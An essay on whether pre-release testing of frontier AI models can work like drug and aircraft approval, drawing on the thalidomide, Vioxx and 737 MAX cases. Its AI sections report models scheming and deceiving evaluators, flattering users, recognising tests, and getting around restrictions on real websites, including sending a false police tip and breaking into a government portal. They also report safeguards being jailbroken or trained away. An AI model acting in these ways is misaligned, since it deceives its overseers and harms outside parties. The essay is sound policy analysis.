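In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for infections such as strep throat. Its chief chemist found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but did not test whether it was poisonous, and the law did not require such a test. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), a few simple animal tests would have shown that the mixture was deadly. Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys.

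The first shipments went out in early September, and the FDA heard of the deaths on 14 October. Nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists set out to find the medicine. One woman said she had destroyed her bottle, but an inspector found it unbroken in the alley where she had thrown it. The searchers recovered just over 234 of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made. The rest killed 105 people, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995). At that rate, the whole batch could have killed more than 4,000.

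The FDA could seize the medicine only because of its name. "Elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not, so the label was false. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to recover it.

A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years. President Franklin Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. The new Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act required companies to test new drugs for safety and send the FDA the results before selling them.

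### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer.

Kelsey thought the safety evidence was inadequate. Under the 1938 Act, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA had not objected within 60 days, but she could restart the 60-day period by declaring the application incomplete. She did so repeatedly, despite constant pressure from the company. About a year later, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application.

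Thalidomide caused deformities in more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, compared with about 17 in the United States, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. Some of the American mothers had obtained the drug abroad, and others had received samples that doctors were allowed to hand out as "investigational". West Germany had more than 2,500 cases, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The United States had about three times as many people, so a similar rate there would have meant roughly 8,000 cases.

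Kelsey could stop thalidomide without predicting the birth defects. She first doubted the quality of the company's data, and later worried about reports of nerve damage. If she had needed to prove the drug was dangerous before stopping it, she would probably have failed, because the decisive evidence did not exist yet.

But that evidence came from countries that had approved the drug. If every country had waited, the companies would have had to find the birth defects in animals or in trials, rather than learning of them from babies in Germany. So the thalidomide case shows clearly how much harm a refusal can prevent, but it is weaker evidence that the tests of the time would have found the harm on their own.

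Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry for more than two years, at first mainly about prices. The thalidomide story created the public pressure he needed to pass his bill, and President John F. Kennedy signed it on 10 October 1962. The law required companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe, and it ended the rule that approved drugs automatically after 60 days. Congress had again acted only after a disaster, but this time the power it had created after the previous one had kept most of the harm out of the country.

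### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. It seemed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials, and the FDA's Sandra Kweder told the Senate that these trials had shown no increased risk of heart attack or stroke (Kweder (2004), in *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*). David Graham, a safety scientist at the same agency, testified that day that one of the trials had found nearly seven times the usual risk of heart attack (Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). Pink Sheet's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review* helps reconcile the two accounts. It reports that the agency's own reviewers had raised the question before approval but found too few cases to answer it.

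A trial of 8,000 patients, published in November 2000, found five times as many heart attacks among people taking a high dose of Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, another painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group, as researchers had thought it intolerable to leave people with severe arthritis untreated. In April 2002 the FDA added information about the risk to the label, but Graham says this had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

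A placebo-controlled trial of 2,586 people, meant to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel, finally settled the question. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues report in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* that 46 people on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. They wrote that the risk appeared only after 18 months, but the journal withdrew that statement in 2006 because of a statistical error. The trial therefore can't show that short-term use was safe. Merck, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year from Vioxx, took it off the market on 30 September 2004 (Berman, 2021).

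A short trial could easily miss a risk of this size. The rate was 1.50 events per 100 patients a year on Vioxx and 0.78 on the placebo. In a three-month trial with 2,000 people in each group, that would mean seven or eight events on Vioxx and about four on the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a million people took Vioxx for a year, the same rates would mean about 7,200 additional events.

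Graham estimated that Vioxx caused between 88,000 and 139,000 additional heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and that 30% to 40% of these people probably died. The Los Angeles Times (2004) calculated that this implied 26,000 to 55,600 deaths. Graham's superior disputed the estimate. Graham had applied risks measured in two trials to millions of other patients, and the trial that compared Vioxx with a placebo found similar numbers of deaths in both groups, although it was too small to settle the matter. Graham's own study of patients' records gave a lower figure of nearly 28,000 cases, which he considered extremely conservative.

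He blamed the agency's structure, because the office that had approved Vioxx was also responsible for acting against it and would have had to admit a mistake. He also said the agency treated an approved drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not. Approval had therefore reversed the burden of proof, creating much the same rule that Robert Kehoe had defended for leaded petrol. Kweder replied that studies of patients' records had given mixed results, and that long placebo trials were the best way to find out. She was probably right about the trials, but patients kept taking Vioxx for almost four years after the first large warning.

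### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft also go through stages. Engineers test the parts on the ground, then test pilots fly the plane, and passengers board only after the FAA has certified it. This process caught at least one problem with the 737 MAX. In March 2016 a Boeing test pilot unknowingly shut off the fuel to one engine because of a badly designed switch. The plane landed safely, and Boeing eventually fixed the switch, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

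The process missed a more serious flaw. The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and that plane also crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

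The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. This practice means the agency does not need to employ an expert on every part of every plane. An international panel concluded that delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the agency is sufficiently involved, but that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently (AVweb's *Review Panel*). Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development without submitting documents on the change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the Boeing employees doing the delegated work were not independent enough.

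The MAX was also the twelfth variation on a plane that the FAA had first certified in 1967. The agency therefore looked mainly at what had changed, and it excused Boeing from installing a modern system for alerting pilots to faults, partly because of the cost. Experts told a government committee that treating the MAX as a new plane would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect". The engineer has the better argument on the alerts, because a new design would have needed the modern system, which some experts think could have reduced the pilots' confusion.

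After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and told airlines to warn their pilots. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

### The cost of delay

Approval can also kill people by keeping useful drugs from them, a problem economists call "drug lag". Before 1992 the FDA took an average of 21 to 29 months to decide on a drug. Congress then let it charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the average is now about 10 months (Pharmacy Times (2025)). In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and three colleagues estimated that the faster decisions had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn as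 unsafe.

That limit looks too low if Graham was right about Vioxx. If each person who died lost only five years of life, his lowest figure implies a loss of 130,000 years from one drug. The fast review may have contributed to the harm. The FDA took six months to review Vioxx. At the pace common before 1992, it would have decided between about August 2000 and April 2001, around the time the naproxen trial's results came out. But that timing would have been luck, because a longer review produces no new evidence unless someone is running a trial in the meantime.

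Officials also have a reason to approve drugs too slowly. People harmed by a dangerous drug can sue and testify to Congress, while patients who die waiting for an effective one usually never learn that it could have saved them.

### Four conditions

Approval before sale works best when harm appears at small scale. A side effect that affects one user in 10,000 has a 26% chance of appearing at least once among 3,000 people. In February 2026 the FDA announced that it would usually require one large trial instead of two, which worried some of its former officials (Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). If each trial gives the drug to 1,500 people, a side effect that affects one in 1,500 has an 86% chance of appearing at least once across two trials, but a 63% chance in one. The change may matter less than these figures suggest, since many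 recent drugs had already reached the market after a single large trial. Some harms won't appear in a trial of any practical size, such as antibiotic resistance, which bacteria evolve partly because millions of people take the drug.

The test subjects also have to resemble the later users. Drug trials rarely include the very old or people with several illnesses, and they often last weeks or months even when patients will take the drug for years. The naproxen trial excluded people taking aspirin to protect their hearts, and they were among those most at risk from Vioxx. Boeing made a similar mistake. It assumed that pilots would react to MCAS quickly and correctly, but the crews of the two planes faced several alarms at once.

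A third condition is that the product stays the same after approval. Patients had taken sulfanilamide safely as tablets and powder before Massengill dissolved it in a poisonous solvent. Today the FDA generally has to approve any change to a drug's formula or strength. The FAA also reviews changes to aircraft, but the watchdog's website still lists its recommendation to update the rule on changed designs as unfinished.

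Finally, the authority must be able to refuse, which takes knowledge as well as legal power. Kelsey had both. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that the FAA had the power to reject MCAS but lacked the expertise to understand it. Refusal is also harder once a product is on sale. Until Congress changed the law in 2007, the FDA could generally only ask companies to study the safety of drugs it had already approved. Merck withdrew Vioxx without an FDA order, three days after it contacted the agency about the placebo trial's results.

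## Does testing AI before release escape the dilemma?

AI developers already test their most capable models before release. The tests have found dangers, and several have changed what a company released or when. But a bad result rarely requires anyone to stop, and tests miss some kinds of harm altogether.

### What testers look for

Some tests measure what a model can do. Testers might ask it to break into a practice computer network, solve laboratory problems relevant to making a biological weapon, or improve another AI system without help. Other tests measure what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives the people supervising it. In "red teaming", testers try to get past the model's safeguards as an attacker would. Companies run most of these tests themselves, bring in outside groups for some, and summarise the results in a "system card" that they publish with the model.

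Two government bodies also test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, concentrates on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons. The UK AI Security Institute tests for the same risks and also for whether models could escape human control. Both rely on companies to give them access voluntarily.

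Testers often have only a few weeks with a model. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, spent three weeks on OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025, whereas the FDA takes 6 to 10 months to review a drug after years of trials. A few weeks is enough for some tests, such as exam questions that a computer can run overnight. But people need time to work out how to get the best performance from an unfamiliar model, and if they fail, they will underestimate what it can do.

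The developer receives the findings and decides what to do about them. The British institute publishes some of its results. The American centre used to publish reports on leading models' capabilities, but the Trump administration has reportedly told it to stop (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

### The duties in force

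The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The developer must evaluate such a model with up-to-date methods, including red teaming, and must reduce the risks it finds. The voluntary code of practice that details these duties lists four risks to assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies that follow the code should also generally use outside evaluators.

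Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce demands that a company give it access to a model so it can evaluate the model itself, or that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This lets the Commission reject a model already on the market, but it does not approve models before release.

California's SB 53 requires less. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. But the law doesn't prescribe specific tests or require outside testing, so a company could comply by publishing a plan for weak tests and following it.

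The New York and Illinois laws are similar to California's, though New York's will give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. Ziosi says California trusts companies to design the safeguards, because they have much of the expertise, while government bodies check their claims. The checking is less developed, since California still needs more capacity to evaluate models. None of the three states requires developers to get an agency's approval before releasing a model.

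### The White House framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Officials finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework covers models' hacking abilities. A developer could therefore take part without showing the government anything about biological weapons or loss of control.

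The public knows little else about the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not classified, but the White House had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The group Protect Democracy then obtained 132 pages through a records request. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who received a copy, thought the pages revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

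There is good reason to keep some details of the tests secret. Developers who knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a detailed hacking test might help hackers. But that doesn't justify hiding the rules about who sees the results and what happens after a bad one. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that an official gave no details on how the government would report results. Because the tests are voluntary, a bad result doesn't legally block a model's release, and if the public never learns of it, the developer won't face public pressure either.

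### The Senate draft

A bill under negotiation in the Senate would go much further. In September, Rozen reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) that negotiators wanted to let the government block the release of models it considers unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

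Much would depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the government had to show that a model was dangerous, developers could release almost anything whose dangers were uncertain, as the makers of leaded petrol did. Requiring developers to show that the risk was acceptably small would make the law work more like drug approval. The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, so a weak version could leave people less protected than they are now.

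*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) explains that senators disagreed about who should run the tests. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said the committee could not take up the bill until after the November election.

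On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published her own outline. She wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set safety standards, government and outside experts to test models continuously, and independent auditors to check that companies comply. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) notes that the outline has no legislative text and leaves enforcement undecided.

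The voluntary route has moved faster. The White House's Joint Commitment with six companies was signed on the day Everett and Gold reported the standstill. It keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But it doesn't give the companies' outside auditors the power to stop a release.

### What testing has found

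Testing can reveal some dangers of AI much earlier than anyone could have found the effects of leaded petrol or social media. If an AI model can help someone make a virus, even a single copy can do so before release, so testers can give it the task in a safe setting and see how far it gets. In Gans's model, society discovers harm only as fast as it adopts a technology, but testers can find some harms before anyone adopts it. Developers can also run the same AI model thousands of times, whereas a drug company has to recruit a new patient for each observation.

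Developers have acted on such evidence several times.

| Model | Concern | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 | It might produce convincing fake news and spam | Released larger versions in stages over nine months |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 2025 | It might help people make biological weapons | Released it with stricter safeguards |
| OpenAI's open-weight models, 2025 | Nobody could withdraw them after release | Delayed release for further safety tests |
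| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | It could find and exploit serious software flaws | Gave access only to selected organisations |

The evidence on Opus 4 came partly from a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out a serious risk, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, although the trial didn't prove that people could have carried out the plans. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, advised against releasing an early version of Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic trained the model further before launching it.

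Anthropic's model Mythos Preview is probably the best example of testing that gave people time to prepare. It found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model to companies and programmers who maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. This head start lasts only until another developer releases an equally capable model.

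Government testers have also helped. In 2025 the American centre found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one working day. The British institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had broken through the safeguards of every system it tested, but that this was getting harder. Its testers needed about ten minutes to find a general way past one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

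These examples show that developers sometimes give up speed or sales because of a test. But outsiders may never hear about it when a developer sees a worrying result and releases the model unchanged, so we can't tell from these examples how often that happens.

### AI and the four conditions

Approval before sale works best for medicines and aircraft when harm appears at small scale, the tests resemble real use, the product stays the same after approval, and the regulator can refuse approval.

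AI meets the first condition for dangerous abilities, but not for every harm. Suppose an agent does something destructive once in every 100,000 tasks. A developer that tests it on 10,000 realistic tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing this happen. If customers then give the agent ten million tasks a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. A million tests would almost certainly reveal this failure. But a million tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. At ten million tasks a day, that could still mean about 30 failures daily.

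Other harms appear only with time or many users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made it flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. The company's usual tests and a small trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Complaints spread quickly once everyone had the update, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In August 2025, after the death of Adam Raine, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a problem that tests using only short exchanges would miss.

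The second condition is harder to meet because models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Volkswagen got about 11 million diesel cars approved for sale by programming them to detect an official emissions test and run cleanly until it ended. On the road, some of the cars sold in America emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring emissions in normal driving. Monitoring AI after release could help in the same way, but only if the first failure outside the test is small enough to survive. Test recognition affects tests of what a model tends to do more than demonstrations of what it can do. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it has the ability, though a poor score is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

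AI clearly fails the third condition. A pill has the same ingredients after approval, but developers update models, customers train them further on their own data, and programmers connect them to web browsers, bank accounts and other agents. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) examines techniques such as better prompting and giving a model tools. Most of the techniques that could be measured improved performance on a relevant test more than using five times the training compute would have. A test of the original model might therefore reveal little about the product people use a year later. California requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a frontier model, which helps, but the developer may not know what its customers have built.

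As for the fourth condition, the American framework is voluntary, and Britain's institute tests models by agreement with their developers. The EU can restrict or withdraw a model but doesn't approve it first. China's security assessment of public chatbots comes closest to approval before sale, but it mostly concerns banned content. The FAA's failure to understand MCAS showed that knowledge matters as much as legal power. An authority with only a few weeks to examine each model could come to rely on the developer's explanation.

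### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of ChatGPT. It can't do this after publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can copy them and run the model privately. When OpenAI delayed its open-weight models in July 2025, Sam Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back."

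Safeguards are much weaker on an open-weight model because users can train them away. In 2023, researchers trained away the safeguards on one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A useful test therefore has to measure what a skilled person could make the model do, rather than how it behaves when released. OpenAI ran this kind of test before releasing its open-weight models in August 2025. It trained versions to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and concluded that they still fell short of its threshold for high risk.

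The White House framework would exempt open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). These models don't yet match the top American ones, and researchers and small companies benefit from studying and adapting them. But a model that lags behind the best can still be dangerous, and releasing its weights is the hardest decision to correct. Cantwell's outline would cover open models.

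A company can also lose control of a model's weights through a leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody leaked the weights online.

### Harm before release

Testing a model before release assumes that it can do little damage before it is released. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam, but they didn't learn where it came from until about two months later and called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

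Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal, which seems fair for the cases it described. It then cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This makes the tests safer but less like real use, so they may miss the behaviour that caused the problem. A good imitation of the internet would help, as long as models behave the same way on it as on the real one.

The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was also an internal one, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have stopped it. In September 2026 a group of campaign organisations asked Senate leaders to require more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally" (ARI (2026)). Anthropic has tried a modest version of this, spending 24 hours checking the behaviour of an early version of Mythos Preview before letting its staff use it widely. A day is very short,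 but checking before internal use is better timed than checking before release, because a developer may use a model for months to write code and do research before selling it.

### Staged release

A developer can make a release easier to correct by giving a model to a few trusted users first and widening access if nothing goes wrong. This follows Collingridge's advice to take small steps and keep monitoring, and it resembles the phases of a drug trial. Staged release works best when the developer runs the model itself, because the developer can then watch for misuse and cut off access.

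Security specialists can show within weeks whether a model finds software flaws, but testing by a few hundred specialists won't show how it affects lonely teenagers. The company also has to wait long enough to learn from each stage of a release. OpenAI spent nine months releasing GPT-2 in stages and found no strong evidence of misuse, but it had little competition then. At the recent rate of progress, a company that waited nine months today would fall about ten points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the White House's 30-day preview would put it only about one point behind. A short delay therefore sets a company back only a little, but developers would probably accept a long one only if their rivals had to wait too.

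### Rules triggered by a measured ability

Developers and governments can also decide in advance what must happen when a model reaches a certain level of ability. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. A policy might require a company to add stronger safeguards and protect the model's weights more tightly before releasing a model that can give real help to someone making a biological weapon.

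If such a rule were law, it could remove much of the response lag. Legislators would do the slow work of writing it before the danger arrived, and a test result would trigger the restriction. The rule would also impose fairly little burden if the worry proved wrong, because it would not restrict a model that never reached the threshold. A threshold based on ability should stay useful longer than one based on training compute.

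The threshold has to leave a margin, though. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 100 on some test, and scores rise by two points a month. If the developer tests every three months, the score could rise six points between tests. New tools might add another five. If the necessary safeguards take four months to build, the score will rise eight more points in the meantime. The rule should then take effect at

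100 − 6 − 5 − 8 = 81.

In reality, nobody knows exactly where the dangerous level is or how quickly scores will rise, so the margin should probably be wider. But a wider margin also restricts more harmless models, and developers will object to that.

Voluntary triggers are also weak because the company can change them. OpenAI's 2025 policy lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate, partly because it thought that stopping while others continued could make the world less safe. This may be a reasonable argument for one company, but it means the promises were least reliable under strong competition. A legal trigger that applied to every major developer would partly solve this problem, although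 a law in one country wouldn't bind developers in another.

### What remains of the dilemma

Testing mainly eases the information problem. It can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone outside the laboratory has the model, which is much better than waiting for people to be harmed. It helps less with harms that depend on many users or months of use, and with behaviour that doesn't appear during tests.

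Even good tests leave some risk when companies release many models. Suppose that one frontier model in ten is dangerous, that tests catch 90% of the dangerous ones, and that they never reject a safe one. Of every 100 models, 91 would pass, and one of those would be dangerous. After 20 such releases there would be about a 20% chance that at least one was dangerous.

Testing before release doesn't remove the problem of entrenchment, because a test can't block a release by itself. By the time a model is ready, its developer may have spent billions of dollars on computers and promised the product to customers, while rivals prepare their own. A bad result is then hard to accept, though withdrawing a model that hospitals, banks and programmers have come to rely on would be much harder. The weeks before release are therefore a good time for an authority to step in, but in the United States no authority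 has clear power to block a model. Even blocking the release would be too late for a danger that arises while the developer is still training the model or using it internally.
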